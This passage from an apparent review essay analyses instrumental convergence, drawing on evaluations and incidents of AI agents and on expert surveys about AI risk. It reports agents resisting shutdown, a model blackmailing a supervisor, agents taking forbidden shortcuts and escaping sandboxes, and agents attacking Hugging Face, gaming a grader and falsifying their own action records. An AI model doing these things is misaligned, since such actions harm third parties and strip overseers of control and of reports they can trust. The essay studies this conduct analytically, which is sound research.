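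The mathematical results of 2026 weaken this objection. OpenAI's model did not need hundreds of thousands of attempts at each problem. Leech and colleagues report about three hours of ordinary computing per result, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) says that almost all came from one agent and one prompt. The model had presumably learned in training much of what Thompson's algorithm had to find by trial and error. But a system can check a proof line by line before anyone else sees it, which it can't do with a plan to deceive an auditor.

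### Surprising solutions and subgoals

These surprises are a reason to be less sure that the accounting system has no way to get its servers just because nobody can think of one. They are inconsistent evidence on whether it would try to get them, since some evolved designs used more material and others used less. Lehman and colleagues describe an optical design that scored twice as well as two earlier families of designs thought likely to be the best possible. One of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick, because the score did not penalise the use of glass. In another experiment, simulated robots evolved to shed all but a few of their cells, because the simulator handled small bodies less precisely and the robots could move by exploiting its errors.

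Some of the other cases look more like instrumental convergence. The radio used an outside resource, one of GenProg's candidates destroyed the standard used to judge it, and Ofria's organisms escaped a check on their growth. But none of these was a planning agent. Selection kept whatever scored well, and a circuit has no concept of a signal or desire for more of it. Survival wasn't even a means to something else for Ofria's organisms, since selection favoured replication directly. In Thorstad's terms, the cases are good evidence that such strategies can be *useful*, since blind selection kept arriving at them, but much weaker evidence that agents with very different goals will *pursue* them.

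A surprising solution can also make extra resources unnecessary. OpenAI's October results include a very slightly faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic operation in signal processing. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) does not expect anyone to use it soon and knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, though he expects that people would find uses for some of the ideas if they understood them. But if the accounting system found a *much* faster way to recheck the ledger and no longer needed the thousand servers, a forecaster who had expected it to rent them would have underestimated its optimisation power and expected too much power-seeking.

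## Resource-seeking and self-preservation in tested and deployed AI agents

Omohundro predicted that capable machines would resist being switched off and break into other machines. Evolved circuits could not test this prediction because they don't plan, but the AI agents of 2025 and 2026 do. These agents are language models that can run commands, go online and work on one task for hours or days. Researchers have given them chances to avoid shutdown or to take resources they were supposed to leave alone, and in July 2026 about 700 of them attacked a real company. Nearly all of the evidence still comes from tests rather than ordinary use, although some tests went wrong and affected real systems.

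### Written answers

The simplest tests only ask a model to write something. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) uses 76 scenarios about six kinds of behaviour, such as evading shutdown, running copies of oneself and hiding unwanted actions. Another AI model scores each answer from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as instrumental. The paper tests whether instrumental answers are more common in models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs.

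Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested 16 successive versions of one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on the same scenarios. After the model had learned from examples, 25% of its answers were instrumental. The share rose to 46% early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then fell to 12% by the end. Between the first version and the last, 13 scenarios stopped producing instrumental answers and three started to. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The 46% peak is less certain because two AI judges agreed on only 55% of the answers there, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing.

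The result is evidence that more reinforcement learning does not always produce more instrumental goals. But the model had nothing to steal and no way to avoid a real shutdown. It may also have learned to write less about plans to steal or avoid shutdown without becoming less likely to carry them out.

### Resisting shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested whether thirteen leading models would resist being shut down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls their study the most comprehensive of its kind. The models had to solve mathematics problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, they received a message that the next request would run a script to shut them down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer more problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 did so in 88 to 95% of runs. When the prompt included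 an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over every other reduced its rate to 2%.

Thorstad finds the original result unsurprising, because the models were told to finish a task and had no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. But this is close to what Omohundro predicted, since Omohundro's chess robot also resists shutdown only because it can't play chess while it is off.

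A team at Google DeepMind found better evidence about why the models resisted shutdown. When the team told three leading models exactly how to comply, which was to keep requesting problems, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team explained that the shutdown was meant to wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one. A model that cared much about its own survival should have resisted more after learning this. The models had probably been unsure which of two instructions mattered more. That is reassuring about their motives, but the developers of the accounting system might not think to mention shutdown in its instructions, and without such an instruction three of the most capable models usually kept working.

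In a test by Lynch and colleagues, which Thorstad also describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional company emails implying that a supervisor was going to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Blackmail is hard to explain as a misread instruction, but it might be role-play. The emails contained a threat, a secret and a deadline, and the model may have continued the story they suggested. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) raise this problem in *Instrumental Choices* about safety tests in which a model has to imagine a situation or act a character. Role-play wouldn't make the behaviour harmless, since a model could play the same part in a real company whose emails resembled the story. But if the model was role-playing, how often it blackmails in such a test would be a poor guide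 to how often it would do so in real use.

One way round this is to detect self-preservation through logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions, as *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes. For example, a model might recommend replacing an outdated system unless it was itself that system. The story would be the same in both cases, so it couldn't explain the difference.

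### Office work with a shortcut

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues built tests that look like ordinary office work. In one, which closely resembles the accounting example, a team's cloud budget has run short and the agent has to keep the service from slowing down. It can cut usage and request an extension, or take a shortcut by using another team's credits without the finance department's approval. In other tasks, the shortcut is to use an account with higher privileges or to disable the controls that are about to shut down a machine. The prompt never mentions the shortcut. Ten models each attempted seven tasks in eight versions, three times per version, and took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%).

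| Version of the task | Share of 210 runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
| The same, with monitoring | 2.9% |
| The same, with success described as critical | 1.9% |
| Critical, with existential stakes | 1.4% |
| Rules on the shortcut left vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
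| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |

Agents took a permitted shortcut in 17 runs when it was useful and in only one when it wasn't, which is fairly direct evidence that usefulness was part of the reason. Blocking the official route had the largest effect. The agent could no longer finish the job by obeying the rules, so obeying them became less useful, although the agent was no more capable than before. Dramatic language about the stakes had no visible effect.

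An audit confirmed that 83 of the 86 cases were shortcuts taken to complete the task. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had already opened a document setting out the rules, so the agents seldom acted out of ignorance. When the official route was blocked in the budget task, GLM-5.1 took another team's credits and wrote that finance would reconcile the transfer later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

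Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in 168 runs each. Differences in ability don't explain this well, because agents completed 99% of the tasks when the official route was open. To predict which models would take shortcuts, a forecaster would have needed to know something about each model's training or past behaviour. Small changes to the task also mattered. In a follow-up, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs where the official route was blocked. Adding either a reminder of the policy or an approved way to report being stuck cut this to four of 18.

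### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 records of their actions and written reasoning. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

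Each agent had to obtain a secret code from a target program by using one specified flaw. This was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs. Within hours the agents worked out how to generate the codes another way, but after reading the research paper about ExploitGym, they expected a grader to check their method and fail them. They spent most of the next few days trying to learn how the grader worked or how to fool it. OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the codes they already had.

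The agents sought access mainly because they thought it would help them pass. METR had AI systems label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one label, and METR did not check the labels carefully. Ninety-seven agents were labelled as seeking information about the grader or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 66 as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials.

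The agents seem to have been pursuing a passing score more than the task as OpenAI had set it. An agent that cared only about exploiting the specified flaw would have had little reason to deceive the grader once it knew the flaw was useless. But wanting to raise their own scores doesn't explain why some agents ran experiments that could end their own runs so that others could learn from the results. Many of these agents expected to fail anyway, because they thought the grader would see that they had already generated the code. Even so, one had a very large budget left and hesitated before concluding, under pressure from other agents, "Sacrifice rational." One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to cooperate in certain cases, which might explain some of this behaviour.

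The idea that agents took OpenAI's instructions too far explains less of their behaviour. Under those instructions, only the specified flaw counted, and agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One gave its reason for going ahead as "task impossible, peers doing it". Requests from other agents may have mattered more, since 25 of the 100 were labelled as joining because of an assignment or a division of labour. There is also little sign that the agents mistook the attack for part of an exercise. METR checked between 10 and 30 records for this and found none in which an agent had decided that hacking Hugging Face was intended.

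Several of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list appear in the attack. Agents collected credentials, obtained administrator rights and built tools for falsifying the records of their own actions. Some passed their notes to other agents before their runs ended. The agents put less weight on survival, which fits Omohundro's argument. He treats survival only as a means, so an agent that expects to score nothing has no reason to protect its run.

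METR thinks the group of 1,200 agents achieved things that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. A forecaster who had correctly estimated what one agent could do would therefore still have underestimated what the group could do. The group also wasted a lot of effort and never found a general way to fool the grader during the period METR studied.

### Claude on the open internet

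In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them. In July Anthropic said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It has since decided that it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

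The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which planned to reach its target by publishing a malicious software package. The model needed an email address to publish it and tried to get a phone number to set one up, so it briefly looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use payment credentials. When this failed, it found a free email service and published the package. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security firm's database. Nobody had suggested that the model get money. This is a very clear example of an agent seeking a resource as a means, and it is equally important that the model stopped looking for money once it could do without it.

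Anthropic tested how far the model's mistaken belief that the internet was simulated could explain its behaviour. It showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only about 1% as real. Anthropic then reran the model from a point just before it committed to the plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its actions hardly changed. It gave up its original route only when the evidence included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The belief had some influence, but the model seems to have held on to it partly because it allowed the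 task to continue.

Two other cases fit different explanations. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company, but assumed the company was a permitted target because it shared the fictional company's name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This case is the best example of an agent taking its instructions too far. In the other case, an internal research model first tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was working inside a complete replica. It stopped as soon as it realised its mistake, though in most reruns it kept going.

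None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits. When Anthropic inserted a reminder that Mythos 5 should touch only the systems named in its task, the model stopped at once in 90% of runs. When three more steps followed the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. An instruction can therefore become much less effective as the agent continues its task.

The grader's role is harder to judge. Anthropic suspects that some models cross boundaries more than others mainly because flawed training tasks rewarded specification gaming, but it hasn't confirmed this. Its best evidence comes from a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, with the technical steps made easy so that the test would measure willingness instead of skill. Eight ordinary Claude models never attacked, while a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to game its scoring attacked in 38% of runs. The ordinary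 models might behave differently outside a simulation, but the comparison still shows how much training can change an agent's behaviour when the attack is easy.

In tests of whether models try to escape the restricted environment they work in, the rate rose from 35% for Opus 4.8 to 59% for Mythos 5, then fell to 15% for Opus 5 and zero for Mythos 5.1. The fall fits Thorstad's expectation that misdirected goals will become rarer as models improve, but the earlier rise does not. Anthropic had left out of its training some tasks that teach models to respect boundaries, which it now calls a mistake. It has also become more careful about removing flawed tasks. The trend therefore partly reflects Anthropic's training choices, a factor that neither Thorstad's prediction nor the opposite one includes.

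These findings are a company's account of its own models, and METR has begun an independent investigation. A separate incident suggests that models can take unauthorised actions even without a configuration error. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during its own testing, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there.

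### Learning to please the grader

A model that pursues the grader's approval behaves just like one that pursues the developers' aims, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate the two by changing what a model believes. They train two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and in the other these preferences are swapped. Both copies are then given a task they can finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

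Højmark and colleagues tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had read that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had read that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across a set of coding tests, later versions also favoured the grader's preferences more strongly over those of users or developers. Their choices changed much less when the documents described conflicts between users' and developers' preferences, so they had not simply become more suggestible.

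This makes a drive to please the grader a more plausible explanation of the Hugging Face attack, but doesn't establish that it was the cause. The attack mostly involved a different model, and OpenAI withheld details of how it trained that model.

Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. Only the second would be seeking approval as a convergent instrumental goal, and their method can't tell the two apart while a grader is present. The first kind could still become dangerous, because controlling the grader would get it more approval than any amount of honest work.

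Varied training may encourage reward-seeking. Suppose training covers 100 kinds of task equally. A habit that helps with only one kind can earn a reward on 1% of the tasks, whereas working out what the grader rewards can earn one on all of them. Training would reinforce this general strategy as often as the habit even if the model tried it a hundred times less often on each task. In a toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is diverse enough. If real training works like this, the broad training that makes agents more capable could also make them more reward-seeking. Forecasters would then have to revise their estimates of ability and motive together.

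### Power beyond the task

Agents in these cases sought credentials, money and control over their graders because these seemed useful, although nobody had assigned them as goals. This supports a modest version of instrumental convergence, but it is weaker evidence that agents with very different final goals will share subgoals. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of one model, working on similar tasks. If reinforcement learning trains many models to pursue a high score, even agents with different tasks may have similar final goals.

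Bostrom's thesis also implies that an agent may gather power before it has a specific use for it. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested for this by having seven models administer a simulated Linux computer. In each session, a model did ten tasks and could see them all from the start, so it had some reason to give itself extra privileges or store tools for later. Some versions warned the agent that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests. AI judges flagged anything that went beyond what a task required, and Azarm and colleagues corrected the results against human judgements. Across 2,800 tasks, each model's estimated rate of power-seeking was between zero and about 5%.

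The judges caught every case when the prompt explicitly told models to seek power, but quieter attempts may be harder to spot. Azarm and colleagues also found that specification gaming and resistance to goal changes were both more common than power-seeking. They don't count this resistance as power-seeking, but preserving one's goals is on Bostrom's list, so their low figures for power-seeking leave out part of what his thesis predicts.

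The Hugging Face attack comes closer, because some agents wrote that general capabilities would be useful to their peers. By 13 July they also had administrator rights to one of OpenAI's internal systems, though METR isn't sure they ever used them. But those peers were mostly trying to pass the same test. One of the main coordinators had hoped that Hugging Face's systems would be connected to the target programs, and it seems to have lost interest when other agents found no connection, although its record ends soon afterwards. An agent that wanted power for its general usefulness would have had a reason to keep that access. Anthropic likewise found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in its four cases.

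This is limited evidence that such goals are absent. METR did not examine what happened after 13 July, when agents compromised more of OpenAI's systems, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Most of the agents also had only hours or days to work, so they had little use for power that would last longer. The accounting system might run for years, closing a new set of books every month, so it would have much more reason to keep a thousand servers in reserve.

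## What experts and forecasters believe about power-seeking, and attempts to change their minds

The attack on Hugging Face and the other cases of 2025 and 2026 are evidence about how AI agents behave, but the second claim is about people. The most direct evidence on it comes from surveys of their beliefs and attempts to change their minds.

### Experts who don't know the term

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, roughly two-thirds of them academics and about 10% of the 1,090 people who received it. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The abstract says that only 21% "had heard of" it, but this leaves out those who knew only the name or a little more.) Yet 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will "spontaneously emerge"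 in sufficiently advanced AI. Many experts therefore expect something like the behaviour without knowing the theory well. They may expect it for another reason, such as that models could pick up these drives by imitating human writing about survival.

Field also reports how strongly each group agreed with various statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
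|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| We can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

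Academics were much more doubtful than safety researchers that existing methods could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The mathematical results of 2026 have made that doubt harder to defend. Academics were also much more confident that people could turn AI systems off, but they were only slightly less inclined to expect drives for self-preservation. If low estimates of capability greatly lowered forecasts of such drives, we would expect a wider gap between the two groups on self-preservation.

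This is weak evidence, because the last statement is about "sufficiently advanced" AI, and someone can agree with it while thinking such AI is centuries away. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Still, the table suggests that the groups disagree less about whether AI systems will try to preserve themselves than about whether people could stop them.

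Experts who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. They were also less likely to think that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own (29% against 41%). If the familiar group is the 21% who knew the term well or fairly well, it contains about 23 people, so the 12-point gap could easily be due to chance.

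Field suggests scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises. But the safety researchers alone could produce a correlation of this size. If all of them knew the term, and everyone else gave the academics' average answer about catastrophic risks whether or not they knew it, the correlation would still be about −0.25. People who go into AI safety learn its vocabulary, and many were presumably worried before they learned it. People already interested in the subject may also have been more likely to answer the survey.

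Field based the survey's nine statements on interviews that Vael Gates had held with 97 machine-learning researchers in early 2022. Gates asked them about the argument that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to make sure nobody shuts them off or limits them, and that this is dangerous. The researchers were fairly evenly split. Those who rejected the argument mostly said that designers would choose an objective that doesn't create the incentive, or that people or other AI systems would keep watch. The first reason is about motive and doesn't require a low estimate of capability, but the second might, since a more capable system is harder to watch.

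Researchers who accepted the argument usually also expected AGI to arrive at some point. Those who expected AGI were more likely than others to accept the argument, but the connection was weaker in this direction. We would expect this if people need to believe in very capable AI, and in something else as well, to find the argument convincing. But part of the difference is arithmetic. Three-quarters of the researchers said at some point that AGI would arrive and only about half accepted the argument, so many who expected AGI must have rejected it.

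### What researchers worry about most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a much larger survey of 4,260 AI researchers, conducted in June and July 2024 with a response rate of 7.6%. Only 3.4% of answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" mentioned existential risk and 4.0% mentioned alignment or control, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 9.9% for other misuse. Respondents were asked for only their top worry, so these figures don't measure how many take power-seeking seriously. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology instead of a potential superintelligence.

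The answers to this question are weak evidence about the probabilities researchers assign. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of human extinction this century, and is certain that criminals are already using AI for fraud, could reasonably name fraud. The results are therefore compatible with a 2023 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to Kestin and Soares (2026) in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* by hand, also admits that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" and points out that a larger group worried about controlling future AI.

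O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied their views are. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubts that most people who answer such surveys carry out a careful risk analysis. If he is right, many of these numbers are quick impressions. A poor intuition about capability would distort such impressions, but they are also likely to change with the wording of the question.

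The 2024 survey contains weak evidence of a link between expected capability and concern. Of the 51% of researchers who agreed that AGI is inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. But those who agreed were also more likely to name privacy (5% against 2%), and there is no obvious reason why expecting more capable AI would have that effect. Researchers who expect AGI may differ from the others in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of their expectations.

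### Where superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith

Dividing a forecast into steps helps show whether people underestimate capability or doubt something else. Carlsmith did this with six premises in a report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that employed him, recommended a $231,000 contract for the company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review the report. Twenty-one superforecasters gave their own probabilities for the premises in September 2022. They then discussed the questions as a team, others joined, and the group made its final forecasts in May 2023.

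The premises concern systems that can plan, understand their own situation well enough to use it, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. Each is about what will happen by 2070 and assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters alone (median) | Superforecasters, May 2023 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
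| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Avoiding unintended power-seeking is much harder than building systems that have the flaw but look attractive to deploy | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
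| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| *Product of the six figures* | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| *Overall probability given* | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

Underestimating capability can't explain the superforecasters' answers in the first three rows, where they gave higher figures than Carlsmith. They thought it more likely than he did that people will be able to build such systems and that keeping them from seeking power will be hard. This counts against the assumption that sceptics simply find instrumental convergence unrealistic.

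The fourth premise is harder to interpret. A forecaster may give it a low probability because the systems are too weak to do a trillion dollars of damage, because developers will find the flaw in testing, or because systems with the flaw will rarely act on it. Only the first reason concerns what the systems can do. The two sides also give similar probabilities for the disaster itself. Multiplying the superforecasters' first four rows gives a 10% chance that power-seeking AI will do this much damage by 2070, compared with Carlsmith's 14%. This is partly because the superforecasters are more confident that people will build the systems. Given that the systems are feasible and the incentives to build them are strong, the superforecasters' figure is 14.5% and Carlsmith's is 26%.

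The largest disagreement is about whether AI systems that had caused a trillion-dollar disaster would go on to disempower humanity. A forecaster who gives this only a 5% chance could be underestimating what the systems can achieve, or could be expecting people to respond to a disaster of that size by shutting systems down and building better defences. Replacing the 5% with Carlsmith's 40% would raise the product from 0.2% to 1.7%, which is still only a third of Carlsmith's total.

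The last row, which Carlsmith regards as substantially a question of philosophy or ethics, accounts for much of what remains. Someone who thinks AI systems might run the world well could accept every forecast of their power and still give this premise a low probability. With Carlsmith's figures for the last two rows, the superforecasters' total would have been about 4%.

The superforecasters also gave AGI, defined differently than in the table, a 12% chance of existing by 2043 and a 40% chance by 2070. The 12% figure now looks very low, given that several forecasters expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. But the group also gave a 6% chance that humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential by 2200 through loss of control of AGI, *assuming* AGI by 2070. Because of that assumption, an error about when AGI will arrive can't explain why the 6% isn't higher, though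 an error about how far AI will advance after AGI could.

The superforecasters also disagreed widely with one another, which the medians don't show. Working alone, they gave probabilities from 0% to 70% for disempowerment, and from 0.001% to 100% for the trillion-dollar disaster. If they share a mistaken intuition about capability, it affects some of them far more than others.

### Whether multiplying premises makes the total too low

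Some people who expect a high risk think that estimating it by multiplying the probabilities of separate premises gives too low an answer, partly because forecasters may avoid extreme probabilities. If six premises each have a true probability of 95%, the probability that all six are true is 74%. A forecaster who thinks 95% sounds overconfident and writes 80% for each premise gets 26%.

Another reason is that forecasters may forget to assume that the earlier premises are true when they estimate a later one. Suppose AI systems are equally likely to be easy or hard to control. Each of three premises has a 10% chance of being true in the easy case and a 90% chance in the hard case. Without knowing which case holds, a forecaster should give each premise 50%, and multiplying these figures gives 12.5%. But the true chance of all three is the average of 0.1³ and 0.9³, or 36.5%. If the first premise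 is true, the hard case is much more likely, so the forecaster should give the next premise more than 50%.

This matters for the disempowerment row. If AI systems have just done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, they are probably quite capable, and people have probably been bad at stopping them. Both are reasons to raise the probability that the systems will disempower humanity. But such a disaster would also cause alarm, which is a reason to lower it, so a forecaster who conditions properly on the damage might raise or lower their estimate.

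Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, had a different complaint when he reviewed the same report. He thought the framing leads forecasters to ask how likely a particular system is to take over, and to overlook how many developers there could be. He would rather ask how likely the world is to reach a state where no developer will deploy a system that disempowers humanity. Using Carlsmith's premises, he put the total risk at 30%. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, likewise thinks that many things must go right for humanity to survive, and put the risk above 77%. Carlsmith agreed that the state Lifland described matters, but thought that asking about good outcomes in general would bring in too many other questions, such as misuse and dangers unrelated to AI.

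Splitting survival into many steps could create the opposite bias. A forecaster who gives 80% to each of six things that must go right will put survival at 26%, even if each of them is in fact almost certain.

Good Judgment's figures don't show a consistent bias in one direction. In May 2023 the group's overall estimate was five times the product of its medians, which fits the worry that multiplying premises gives too low an answer. But when the superforecasters worked alone, their median overall estimate was a third of the product. Multiplying medians can also be misleading when each person's estimates are consistent. Suppose three people give two premises 90% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%, but two of the three people's own estimates multiply to 9%.

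A few individuals did give overall risk estimates that don't follow from their answers on the premises. One superforecaster with AI expertise put the overall risk at 15%, though their probabilities for the six premises multiply to 0.4%. This person may have noticed that the product was too low, or may have been thinking of routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out.

Carlsmith did not move far towards the superforecasters' estimates. He had read some of their written reviews and wasn't persuaded, and he was unsure how much to trust their record on such long-term questions. But he became somewhat more sceptical of his own estimate. He reasoned that if higher numbers from them would have made him more worried, lower numbers should make him at least a little less worried. He also suspected that good forecasters may do better because of how they weigh each consideration, which is hard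 to put into an argument.

### Readings, interviews and a public talk

A short text seems to do little to change experts' minds. Field had participants rate the nine statements, read a brief passage and rate the statements again. The passage was one of four, assigned at random:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, on why AI might not do what people want
- part of Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which is mainly about other technologies
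- a vivid account of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"
- a *WIRED* article about preventing the malicious use of AI, as a baseline.

Concern rose slightly, but the effect wasn't statistically significant, and people reacted much the same way to very different texts. Field takes this as a sign that experts have robust worldviews, but the experiment may just have been too small to detect an effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the difference between two texts would have to be at least about 0.6 points for groups of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is a lot to expect from less than five minutes of reading.

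The experiment doesn't test the second claim either, because nobody measured whether the readers' estimates of capability changed. Some clearly didn't accept the capability forecasts they had read, so they had no reason to draw further conclusions from them. One complained that a text extrapolated "naively" from a graph, and argued that the same reasoning would predict transistors smaller than physics allows.

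Talking to people individually may work better. Gates contacted the interviewed researchers again five to six months later, and 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. During the interviews, 41% of those asked said they had changed their mind about something, though Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have done so. Of 30 researchers who said at some point that AGI would never happen, nine also gave a date for it, at least some of them later in the conversation. This is closer to the correction that the second claim requires. But the results are self-reported, and a lasting effect on beliefs need not be a higher forecast of power-seeking.

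On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Before and after, Kestin and Soares asked people for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment if companies can develop it largely unimpeded. They could match the before and after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people who came.

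The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it. Among those who had heard a little about the arguments before, 60% raised their answer and nobody lowered it. Among those who had heard a great deal, 22% raised their answer and 3% lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their answer, and two lowered it.

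The talk clearly persuaded some newcomers, but it is hard to tell what it persuaded them of. It covered both what superintelligent AI could do and why it might not do what people want, and the survey didn't ask about these separately. There was no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard. Newcomers' confidence also rose more than other people's, but nobody can yet tell whether this was justified because the event they were forecasting hasn't happened.

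Before the talk, people in the Harvard audience who knew more about the arguments did not give significantly higher estimates of the risk, unlike the more knowledgeable of Field's experts. This is another reason to doubt that learning the arguments necessarily makes people more worried.

Attempts to change people's forecasts of AI risk have had small measured effects on experts and larger ones on newcomers. Simple exercises have corrected exponential growth bias, but nobody has found an equally simple way to teach people what a capable agent will do.

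### Eight weeks of discussion

After the 2022 tournament failed to bring the views of experts and superforecasters closer together, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023, with more time and better-informed opponents. It recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

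For eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote to one another and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants didn't attribute their changes to the discussion.

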